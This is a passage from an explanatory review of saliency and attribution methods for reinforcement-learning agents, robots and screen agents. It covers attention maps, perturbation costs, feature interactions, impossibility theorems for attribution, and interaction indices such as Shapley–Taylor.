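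Much of SARFA's advantage in the two-action example comes from comparing probabilities instead of logits. If the blur method's formula used probabilities, it would score region A at 0 and region B at 0.21. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because logits produced sharper maps.

SARFA's scores also depend on the units of reward. If the same agent had Q-values of 0.05 and 0.04, and covering region B swapped them, the agent would still change its action, but the score would be about 0.01.

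Puri and colleagues also tried the maps on chess players. They acknowledge that SARFA only removes things, so it can't show that a move depended on a square being empty. They also acknowledge that removing things can create impossible states, such as a game of Pong without a paddle.

### Attention maps inside the agent

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained agents with a built-in attention mechanism on 57 Atari games. A convolutional network with a memory turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key, which is a list of numbers for matching, and contents, which are the numbers it can pass on. A second network, which chooses the action, produces a query from what it has stored at earlier steps. The agent compares the query with every key and converts the results into weights that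 add up to 1:

weight of cell i = exp(query · keyᵢ) / sum over all cells of exp(query · key)

answer = sum over all cells of weight × contents

The agent produces four queries, and so four maps, at each step. The second network receives the answers but never the grid, so a cell with a weight of zero in all four maps contributes nothing at that step. A heatmap of the weights therefore shows numbers the agent used to choose its action, whereas a blur map comes from extra runs on altered frames.

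Mott and colleagues checked the maps in three ways. They set all attention weights below a tenth of the largest one to zero, and the agents' performance in four games held up. They also pasted a fish into the frames of Seaquest, a submarine game, when and where none had appeared in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the image, so the agent turned back and fired again. Finally, they drew blur maps for the same agents, which matched the attention maps well.

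Even so, Mott and colleagues warn that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". One reason is that each cell also contains information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, which the convolutional layers and the memory mix in before the agent computes any weights. A cell may therefore be bright because of something that was there several frames ago.

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Suppose one cell has a weight of 0.9 and contents of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and contents of 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to the answer, so the second cell contributes more than five times as much, even though its lower weight makes it darker on the map.

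Researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain. Mott and colleagues argue that their maps give stronger assurance than other saliency methods that the highlighted regions cause the agent's actions. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026), a robotics paper, cites a mathematical critique by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau and treats raw weights as an unreliable guide to importance. The fish experiment shows that an object the agent attends to can change what it does, but not that the weights rank regions correctly. Mott and colleagues' agent is also a favourable case, because everything it gets from the frame passes through the four maps. Large models usually have many attention layers and connections that bypass them, so a region with a low weight in one layer may still affect the action.

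### What one frame leaves out

Mnih and colleagues' agents receive four frames at a time. If the saliency software erases the ball from only the newest frame, the other three still show where it was and how it was moving. The ball can then get a low saliency score even though the agent depends on it.

Greydanus and colleagues' agents receive one frame at a time but keep a memory vector, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Blurring the current frame doesn't affect what the vector already holds. While a strong Pong agent was preparing a winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and needed little information from each frame. But the agent may also have been tracking the ball using a position and speed already stored in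 its memory vector.

To measure the importance of memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while the results for Space Invaders were less clear. They call the findings preliminary, because the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Blurring the frame at the same moments would be a useful comparison. Even a clear result would give only one number per time step, because the memory vector has no spatial layout to display as a heatmap. That number also wouldn't show what the memory contains.

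Delayed reward also makes saliency maps harder to interpret. A policy map shows how a change to the frame affects the next action, but a small change in that action can decide the game much later, and a large one may not matter. A value map shows only how the change to the frame affects the agent's prediction of future reward.

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measures delayed effects by rerunning the whole task. Kim and Park studied a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They divided a successful run into phases at the points where the arm's movements changed. Then they replaced one input during one phase, for example by swapping the wrist camera's image for an average image, and let the simulated robot continue to the end. An input's score depends on how much it contributes to the robot's success, averaged over many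 combinations of the other inputs.

The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. To test the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the top-ranked inputs and measured how much success fell. Their method scored 0.810, compared with 0.670 for a ranking by immediate change in the action and 0.278 for a random one. A simpler method that also reran the task, but removed only one input at a time, scored 0.780, which was not clearly worse. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from following the task to its end.

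The reruns also show how the effects of an early loss of information can grow. In one group of cases, the arm's average distance from its original path grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm, yet the robot could still succeed without returning to that path. The method lacks detail because it gives each camera only one score per phase. Kim and Park also tested only one model, in simulation, with one successful run per task as the reference.

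### Robots that follow written instructions

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, so there may be no single action like "left" whose probability can be tracked. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) instead measures how much the whole list changes. Its method combines RISE's random masks with a blur like that of Greydanus and colleagues. It blurs random parts of the image in 100 different ways and adds up the resulting changes in the action.

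*ActGaze* (2026) hides part of the image and measures how much worse the model then predicts the movement a human demonstrator made. The paper warns that this score does not measure a physical causal effect. Masking can produce images unlike those in training, and another camera may supply the missing information. *VLA-Trace* (2026) tests attention maps by hiding the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background to find out whether the robot needs the regions the maps highlight.

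Agrawal and colleagues combine attention with gradients. For each attention weight, they compute:

relevance = the larger of 0 and (weight × gradient of the output with respect to that weight)

A large weight counts only if raising it would increase the output, which here is the overall size of the numbers the model computes while planning its movements. The model plans by refining random noise in 32 steps, and the software combines the relevance from all the steps into a 16-by-16-cell heatmap for each camera.

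They compared this method with raw attention in two sets of simulated tasks by hiding the image patches each one selected. In Meta-World, with 10% of the patches hidden, the robot succeeded in 18.8% of attempts when the patches were selected by their method, 35.4% when they were selected by raw attention from the early layers, and 65.8% when they were selected at random. In LIBERO, raw attention lowered success more than their method did, to 41.5% against 59.5%, while random selection left it at 84.5%. Both kinds of map find regions that matter, but neither is consistently better.

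The Meta-World results also support the concern about delayed effects. When Agrawal and colleagues measured only the immediate change in the planned movements, raw attention did slightly better than their own method. Their method did much better only when the robot had to finish the task with the patches hidden.

Some of Agrawal and colleagues' heatmaps highlight corners of the image that are irrelevant to the task. They attribute this to the vision transformer that processes the images, a type of network known to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If they are right, a bright corner marks where the network stores the information, and a reader can't tell from the heatmap which part of the scene it came from.

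Robots that navigate buildings also rely on earlier views. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to walk past a pool table and stop in front of a television. When the robot stops, the television may be visible only in a recent frame, while older frames show the pool table. The method scores each word in the instruction against each patch in the current and past frames, again by multiplying attention by its gradient. It then estimates which part of the instruction each frame relates to, and adjusts the current map using past frames that match the current stage of the instruction.

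Yao and colleagues found that an existing method's maps hardly changed along a route, with an average similarity of 96.8% between stages, compared with 57.4% for their own method. The lower similarity alone doesn't show that their maps are more faithful, since random maps would also vary. Their masking test is better evidence. On one set of routes, hiding the regions their method highlighted reduced the model's support for its chosen action much more than hiding those highlighted by Grad-CAM (32.0 against 17.7 on their measure, after subtracting the effect of random masks). On another set, the two methods were nearly equal, at 28.5 and 27.8. Yao and colleagues also report that their maps overlap more with objects relevant to the instruction, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

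### Agents that operate screens

In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reads a phone's screen, writes a short thought and then taps. They divided each screenshot into regions and searched for a small set that could preserve the agent's output when everything else was hidden, and whose removal made that output less likely. On 936 tasks that each required one tap, they checked whether the top-ranked region overlapped the correct button.

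Chen and colleagues' agent sometimes tapped the right button while the saliency map highlighted another part of the screen. Rewarding correct taps during training raised its success rate from 84.6% to 87.7%, but the share of maps that overlapped the button fell from 81.5% to 76.9%. When they instead penalised reliance on regions outside the button during training, the success rate rose to 89.2% and the overlap share to 86.2%. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance, and they stress that overlap doesn't prove the agent relied on the button.

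The maps also explain the thought and the tap together by adding up the probabilities of all the words and numbers in the output. A thought can have a dozen words or more, while the tap is a pair of coordinates. A bright region may therefore have influenced mainly what the agent wrote rather than where it tapped.

*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) changes the web page itself and counts the agents' clicks, instead of using a saliency map. Agents were more likely to click an item with a high-contrast background, and nearly all of them clicked an item less often when it moved from the top of the page to the middle or bottom. This kind of experiment directly measures what agents do when the page changes, but only for the features the experimenters thought to vary.

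## How fast are the maps, and what does the speed buy?

Some saliency maps take little longer to compute than the agent's decision, while others take hundreds or thousands of times as long. The time depends mainly on how many times the software runs the network. A forward pass computes the outputs from the image, as the agent does every time it acts. A backward pass starts from one output and works back to the pixels.

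### Counting network passes

Gradient maps and layer-wise relevance propagation each need one forward and one backward pass, although the propagation rules for dividing relevance add some computation. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) found that relevance propagation took at most about ten times as much computation as the original computation alone. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every step between the baseline and the image.

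The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues needs a separate forward pass for each blurred copy of a frame. Their frames are 80 by 80 pixels, and blurring around every fifth pixel in each direction gives 16 × 16 = 256 copies. An episode of 2,000 frames therefore takes 512,000 passes. Blurring around every pixel would take 12.8 million. The value map uses the same passes, so it adds none.

| Method | Passes per frame | Passes per 2,000-frame episode |
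|---|---|---|
| Gradient or relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2,000 of each |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100,000 of each |
| Blur, every fifth pixel | 256 forward | 512,000 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 forward | 2 million |
| RISE, 3,000 masks | 3,000 forward | 6 million |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 regions | up to 1,048,576 forward | about 2.1 billion |

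An exact Shapley value averages a region's effect on the output over all subsets of the other regions. With n regions there are 2ⁿ combinations of visible and hidden regions, so each added region doubles the number of passes through the model. Ten regions need up to 1,024 passes. The 256 points of the blur method's grid would need about 10⁷⁷, which no computer could carry out. In practice, researchers add the regions in a limited number of random orders and average the results. The number of passes is then roughly the number of regions times the number of orders, so 100 orders of 256 regions would take about 25,600 passes per frame.

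### Measured running times

Huber and colleagues timed five perturbation methods on Atari agents, using an Nvidia GTX TITAN X graphics card and frames of 84 by 84 pixels. These are some of their results:

| Method and setting | Seconds per map |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, patches 1 pixel wide | 10.94 |
| Occlusion, patches 2 pixels wide | 2.80 |
| Occlusion, patches 4 pixels wide | 0.69 |
| Blur, radius 1 | 22.84 |
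| Blur, radius 5 | 0.99 |
| RISE, 3,000 masks | 5.09 |
| RISE, 1,000 masks | 1.54 |
| LIME, fast setting with 1,000 samples | 1.06 |
| LIME, slowest setting | 33.64 |

The occlusion times closely follow the number of passes. Doubling the patch width leaves a quarter as many positions to test and cuts the time to about a quarter. But creating the altered images also takes time. Using blurred circles of radius 1 instead of black ones roughly doubled SARFA's time per map, from 12.05 to 23.70 seconds. LIME also has to divide the frame into superpixels and fit its weighted sum, which takes much longer when there are many small superpixels.

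At 0.99 seconds per map, a 2,000-frame episode takes 33 minutes. With a blur radius of 1, it takes almost 13 hours.

Slow map generation also limited how thoroughly Huber and colleagues could tune the methods. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings, but on only 10 frames each, because the slower methods would have taken too long on the full 1,000. They also ruled out settings that needed more than three seconds per map. For occlusion, this excluded patches one pixel wide, the setting that scored best on their faithfulness test. But more computation did not always improve the score. Blurring with a radius of 1 took four times as long as with a radius of 2 and scored lower.

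Gradient maps are much faster than blur maps on comparable tasks. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) timed both for an agent that drives a simulated car. On an RTX 2080 Ti card, a blur map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds, which is about 460 times as fast. The car's camera takes a picture every 0.05 seconds, so it takes about 19 more before a blur map is ready.

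Running times from different studies are hard to compare, even when the hardware is the same. *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023), a study of crack-detection software, also used an RTX 2080 Ti. Its fastest method, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, took 0.251 seconds per image, over 100 times as long as Xing and colleagues' gradient maps. Relevance propagation took about one second, and integrated gradients with 50 steps was the slowest. Xing and colleagues' agent has a small five-layer network and receives smaller images.

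Software can also save time by processing many images at once. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) tested classifiers used in computer security and found gradients and relevance propagation faster than the other methods by orders of magnitude, partly for this reason. The altered copies in a perturbation method are independent of one another, so software can process them together too. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

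### Readable maps at the cost of a gradient

Gradient maps are faster to compute than blur maps, but they are often speckled and usually harder to read. Xing and colleagues tried to get both speed and readability by training a new agent whose gradient maps resemble the original agent's blur maps. Their method builds on policy distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the behaviour of a trained "teacher".

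They first compute blur maps for a sample of the teacher's frames and rescale each map so that its highest score is 1. The student then learns by minimising:

loss = average over pixels of (B × student's gradient score) + α × D

B is 1 if the pixel's score in the teacher's blur map is at most 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The first term therefore penalises the student for being sensitive to pixels with low scores in that map. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities, which keeps their behaviour similar, and α sets its weight.

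The slow maps are still needed, but only during training. Xing and colleagues computed 2,500 of them for the driving agent, which would take about 40 minutes at 0.97 seconds each. After training, the student's maps take no longer to compute than other gradient maps, and the student performs about as well as the teacher.

The evaluation used a small grid world in which a red agent has to pick up a green object. The agent and the green object were assumed to be important and the empty tiles unimportant, and each map was scored on how well it separated the two groups, with 1 meaning perfect separation. The teacher's gradient maps scored 0.840, its blur maps 0.989 and the student's gradient maps 0.997. But guided backpropagation scored 0.993 on the teacher without retraining. The student's clearest advantage was that its maps gave the empty tiles no saliency.

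This test compares the maps with what the researchers expected the agent to need, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The training also directly rewards low gradients in regions the blur maps mark as unimportant, but a pixel with a low gradient can still matter. The student is a different network from the teacher, so its maps do not explain the teacher. Someone who wants to benefit from them has to use the student as the agent.

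In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster method that didn't require retraining the model. They studied a classifier that detects prostate cancer in scanned tissue, not an agent. A scan can be more than 200,000 pixels long, so the software cuts it into overlapping tiles and explains each one separately. For a scan with 1,499 tiles, occlusion took 26.87 minutes on an NVIDIA A40 card, relevance propagation took 2.98 minutes, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, took 2.20 minutes. Occlusion used 36 gigabytes of the card's memory, while HiResCAM used 1.6. The team's own implementation of HiResCAM reduced the time for all 87 of their scans from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

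A separate test of faithfulness removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how the classifier's output changed. HiResCAM did better than occlusion, while relevance propagation did worse despite being about nine times as fast. A method's speed therefore doesn't indicate how faithful its maps are. Faster maps can also have practical drawbacks. A pathologist who examined the HiResCAM maps found that they identified some cancer patterns well but produced many false positives.

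### What fast maps make possible

Fast maps can be displayed live. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for debugging networks that steer cars. The method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer. Starting with the deepest layer, it enlarges the average, multiplies it by the average from the layer before, and repeats this with the result until the map is the size of the image. The network has already computed the feature maps to steer, so the method needs less computation than a forward pass. On a GTX 970M card, it took 2.0 milliseconds per map, compared with 24.6 for relevance propagation.

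VisualBackProp achieves this speed by leaving out part of the network. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that it ignores the fully connected layers, which turn detected features into an action, so its maps may not show what contributed to the output. If one network controlled both steering and braking, it would produce the same map for both. Bojarski and colleagues found its maps very similar to those from relevance propagation, but they compared the maps by eye.

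Fast maps also let researchers follow agents through training. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four Atari games, and repeatedly computed maps for the same 50 frames as the agents learned. They chose relevance propagation partly because it takes less computation than perturbation, but their version needs more than one backward pass. It first finds the neurons in a 512-neuron layer that together account for at least 90% of the relevance, then makes a separate map for each. Computing power still limited how often they could measure. Slower methods are possible on a smaller scale. When they repeated the analysis with other methods, including blurring, they used five agents per algorithm.

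Gradient maps are fast enough to use during training. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents on recorded movements of simulated robots without rewards, and give them a task only afterwards. In each round of training, the software computes the gradient of a Q-value with respect to the image, keeps the highest-ranked pixels and masks the rest. The part of the network that processes images learns to provide enough information, from either the masked or the full image, to predict what happens next and which action the robot took. A gradient map adds little computation per image, whereas a blur map like that of Greydanus and colleagues would add 256 forward passes.

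Sun and colleagues varied how much weight masked images got in training on four tasks with a simulated two-legged walker. The average return, or total reward, rose from 341 with no weight to 439 at a weight of 0.5, then fell to 396 at a weight of 1. They suggest that too much focus on the salient regions makes the network miss other information about how the walker moves. The improvement shows that the masks were useful for training, but it doesn't show that they accurately marked what the network relied on. The masks could also have helped by making the training images more varied, which a comparison with random masks could test.

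### The cost of other explanations

A counterfactual image is an altered frame that would change the agent's action, such as a Breakout frame with the ball moved far enough to make the paddle change direction. One way to make one is to adjust the frame in small steps until the action changes. If each step needs a forward and a backward pass, 100 steps need 200 passes, slightly fewer than a blur map but 100 times as many as a gradient map. Making the result look realistic may also require training a generative model on frames from the game. Once trained, the model may need only a few passes per image.

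A readable substitute policy, such as a decision tree that imitates the agent, requires most of its computation at the start. Recording the agent's actions takes one forward pass per frame, so recording a million frames takes about as many passes as making blur maps for two 2,000-frame episodes. Fitting the tree takes further computation, but afterwards explaining a frame no longer requires running the agent's network. The human work may take more effort than the computation, because a tree that makes decisions from individual pixels would be hard to read. Someone would first have to build software that turns each frame into quantities such as the positions of the ball and the paddle, and then check how often the tree and the agent choose the same action.

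Gradient maps take much less time to compute than to read. At the speed Xing and colleagues measured, computing maps for 2,000 frames takes about four seconds. A person who looked at each map for five seconds would need almost three hours.

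## Why can a map not show how features work together?

A saliency map scores regions of an image one at a time, so it does not show how they combine to produce the output. It also covers a single frame, so it does not show how the agent behaves in other states. The complaint that saliency maps are not "global" can refer to either limitation, and solving one does not solve the other. A researcher could have a map of every frame in a game and still not know how the ball and the paddle together determine the agent's move.

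### One map for two rules

In a feature interaction, one feature's effect on the output depends on another feature. The smallest example has two regions, each containing one object. An AND detector outputs 1 only if both objects are present, and an OR detector outputs 1 if at least one is present.

| Visible objects | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
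| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both objects are in the frame, so both detectors output 1. With occlusion, covering either object lowers the AND detector's output to 0, so each object scores 1. Covering either object doesn't change the OR detector's output, because the other is still visible. Both objects therefore score 0, and the map is as blank as it would be for a network that ignored the image, even though the OR detector works and depends on exactly these objects.

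Gradients can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to more than 1, so both gradients are zero when both inputs are 1.

OR-like behaviour is common in real image classifiers. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched images for small sets of patches, any one of which was enough for a confident classification. It found about two such sets per image when the sets could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch.

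Shapley values avoid the blank map by averaging an object's effect over the orders in which the objects could be added. For the AND detector, an object adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its average is 0.5. For the OR detector, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which also averages 0.5, so the two detectors get identical maps.

Integrated gradients also gives each object 0.5 under both rules if AND is written as x₁x₂, OR is written as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and the baseline is 0. LIME does the same if it weights all the masked copies equally and includes a constant in its weighted sum. The constant is −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR, but a heatmap doesn't show it. Any method must give each object 0.5 under both rules if its scores add up to the whole rise in the output and interchangeable objects get equal scores.

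The number that separates the two rules is the interaction term:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

The interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. A positive term means that the objects together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative term means that they partly duplicate each other. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that the term is zero if the features don't interact, because adding one has the same effect whether or not the other is there. For example, the term is 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the toy agent that scored 3 for the ball and 1 for the paddle.

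Two objects can each be present or absent, which gives four possible situations for each detector. A full description therefore takes four numbers: the output with neither object, the effect of each object alone, and the interaction. A saliency map has one number per object and no number for the interaction.

### The ball and the paddle

The right move in Breakout depends mostly on where the ball is relative to the paddle. A simplified agent could output 1 (move) when the ball and the paddle are on opposite sides of the screen and 0 (stay still) when they are on the same side. The software removes an object by averaging the agent's output over both sides where the object could be.

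If the ball is on the left and the paddle on the right, the output is 1. Removing one or both objects lowers it to 0.5, because what remains doesn't determine whether they are on the same side. Each object has a Shapley value of 0.25. The interaction term is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. It accounts for the whole rise from 0.5 to 1 because neither object changes the output on its own.

A second agent responds to the ball and the paddle separately. Its output starts at 0.5. A ball on the left adds 0.25 and a ball on the right subtracts 0.25, while a paddle on the right adds 0.25 and a paddle on the left subtracts 0.25. In the same frame, its output is also 1 and its Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.25, the same as the first agent's. If the ball and the paddle swap sides, the first agent still moves, but the second agent's output falls to 0 and it stays still. A viewer who had seen only the map of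 the original frame could not have predicted this difference.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested saliency methods on classifiers of artificial images. Some of these images contain two shapes, each with a positive or negative sign, and the label depends on whether the signs match, so neither shape predicts it alone (described in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, 2025). Across the benchmark's one linear and three non-linear problems, popular methods often did no better than random scores or simple edge detection. They gave importance to pixels that had no statistical relationship to the label.

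### What the impossibility theorems prove

Someone who wants to know about only one feature may not care about interactions. However, several popular methods cannot reliably answer questions about single features either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider two such questions:

- Would increasing the feature raise or lower the output?
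- Does the output respond at all when the feature changes within a certain range?

A developer might ask the second question about a pixel in the score display to find out whether the agent relies on something it should ignore.

The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, have both properties.

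The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range being asked about. A black baseline usually does for a bright pixel. The second is that the possible models are varied enough that, for any model, there are others that behave the same inside the range but continue differently outside it, in straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

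Under these assumptions, no procedure that uses only the scores can guarantee better answers than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a procedure by its sensitivity, the chance that it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity, the chance that it correctly rules out a behaviour that is absent. Both are worst cases over all the possible models. The theorem is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

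Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In both cases the sum is 1, and no way of using the scores can make it higher.

A single pixel is enough to show why. Suppose its current value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires its score to be f(1) − f(0). In one model, the output falls from 0 to −1 as the pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then climbs back to 0 at 1 and keeps rising. In another, each rise and fall is reversed. The pixel scores 0 in both models, but brightening it slightly further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. A reader who took the 0 to mean "no effect" would be wrong about both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any score and any two behaviours near the current value.

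Real training might rarely produce such awkward models, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them for image classification. They varied one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the network's response with a prediction based on the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

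The image results are about single pixels in classifiers, whereas people usually read a heatmap by looking at whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test groups, and none of the models was an agent.

The theorems also have limits. A gradient gives the correct sensitivity if the change is small enough. Knowing more about the model can also help, and all these methods describe a linear model correctly. The theorems don't cover occlusion because it is not complete. Its scores for the AND detector add up to 2, although the output rises only from 0 to 1. But a method that the theorems don't cover may still be unreliable, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has proved mathematically when methods such as RISE can be trusted.

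Their own suggestion is to decide on the question first and then answer it by running the model many times. To find out whether the output responds to one pixel, a researcher can try n random values of the pixel within the range. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability of at least:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in the output that counts, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten pixels that may act together, the same settings require about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. That is almost seven times as many runs as a RISE map with 3,000 masks needs, but it comes with a guarantee.

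### Tests on models with known rules

A map should at least highlight all the regions involved in an interaction. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested this on image classifiers whose rules they controlled. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. For the AND rule, they labelled an image 1 only if both boxes were present, and trained a network on these labels. They then checked that the network had learned the rule by testing it on new images, including pairs that differed in only one object.

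Other networks learned conditional rules. If the small box was present, one network had to report whether the large box was also there; otherwise, it had to identify the letter. In all, two simple rules depended on one object and five complex rules depended on several. Kim and colleagues tried ten leading saliency methods on each rule, including gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM.

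They measured how well the brightest pixels overlapped the objects the network used, with 0.5 as the threshold for a correct map. Most methods did reasonably well on average for the simple rules, but none reached the threshold for the complex ones. On a second measure, the share of the total score that fell on the relevant objects, the best methods only just reached 0.5 on average for the complex rules. In some kinds of images, irrelevant objects received more of the score than relevant ones.

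Integrated gradients highlighted almost every object under every rule. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for a network that read only the letter. A user who didn't know the rule could not have worked it out from these maps.

The results were similar for two larger networks, and worse when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The images are much simpler than an Atari game, so the poor results are unlikely to come from cluttered scenes. The test is also lenient, because a map that highlighted only the two boxes would get full marks without showing whether the network needed both boxes or only one.

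Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used formulas instead of trained networks for their main test. They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms, in which some terms combined several features. One of their examples is:

F(x) = x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

Carmichael and Scheirer knew the true contribution of each term, but LIME, SHAP and the three other methods they tested score only single features. If a term combined features 1 and 2, for example, they added a method's scores for those features and compared the sum with the term's contribution. This made the test easier, because the methods didn't have to separate an interaction from the effects of single features. Even so, the errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction.

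SHAP did best. On three real tabular datasets, its error was at most 0.003 on a scale where 0 means the scores have the right proportions. On small images of handwritten digits, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.253 for LIME. But scores can add up to the right total without showing the rule. In both the AND and OR examples, the Shapley values add up to 1, which is what the two objects contribute together.

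### Scoring pairs and groups

The obvious reply to all this is that researchers can score combinations as well as single features. The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues does this for groups up to a chosen size. When that size is two, the method works as follows:

1. Each single feature is scored by how much the output changes when it is added to an empty input.
2. The software puts all the features in a random order and picks a pair.
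3. It computes the pair's interaction term with all the features that come before both of them visible.
4. It averages the result over many orders.

For the AND detector, the objects score 0 and 0 and the pair scores 1. For the OR detector, the objects score 1 and 1 and the pair scores −1. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and the two rules are now easy to tell apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a related method, Integrated Hessians, which uses second derivatives instead of removing features.

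The computation needed to measure interactions grows quickly. An exact interaction index needs as many forward passes as exact Shapley values do. A simpler version tests each pair of regions once, but a grid of 256 regions, as in the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, contains 32,640 pairs, so even this takes about 128 times as many forward passes as testing single regions. The same grid contains about 2.8 million groups of three.

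Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest two shortcuts: sampling a limited number of orders, or examining only the features with high individual scores. The second shortcut would keep both objects in the OR example if the scores came from Shapley values or integrated gradients, which they used, but would discard both if the scores came from occlusion.

Estimating interactions now takes much less computation. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) run the model on a sample of masked inputs and train decision trees to predict its output from which features are visible. They can then compute the interactions between features in the trees exactly, without running the original model again. In one example, they use 2,048 runs to estimate how image patches and caption words interact in a model that matches images with text, fewer than the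 3,000 masks used for a typical RISE map.

The trees may not copy the model perfectly, so the method can add a correction based on random sampling. For pairs, the variance of this correction can grow in proportion to the number of features, and for groups of three, in proportion to the square of that number. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Interactions between a few dozen regions are now practical to compute for occasional frames, but reliable scores for larger groups are still hard to get.

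Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, applied interaction scores to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than top human players. KataGo receives a description of the board instead of a picture, but it has a value network, which estimates how likely a player is to win. For a group of stones S, the interaction is:

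I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Here v(T) is the network's estimate, on a logarithmic scale, when only the stones in T remain, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones. For two stones, the formula gives the interaction term from the AND and OR example. Zhou and colleagues also added OR effects, which apply if any stone in the group is present. The computation required limited them to ten stones per position, five of each colour, which already gives 1,024 possible boards. They kept all the other stones fixed as background.

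Most of the interactions were negligible, but explaining a single position still took about 100 to 250 of them. Zhou and colleagues considered this too many for teaching people, so they looked for groups of stones that recurred in many interactions. Professional players could make sense of some of these groups but found others confusing, such as three stones that the network counted in White's favour. A complete and accurate list of interactions can therefore still leave people unsure what the program is doing.

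The list also depends on which kinds of interaction it allows. If it allows only AND effects, the OR detector needs three entries (1 for each object and −1 for the pair). With OR effects, it needs a single entry of 1. Zhou and colleagues chose the mixture of the two that kept the total size of the effects small, which favours short lists.

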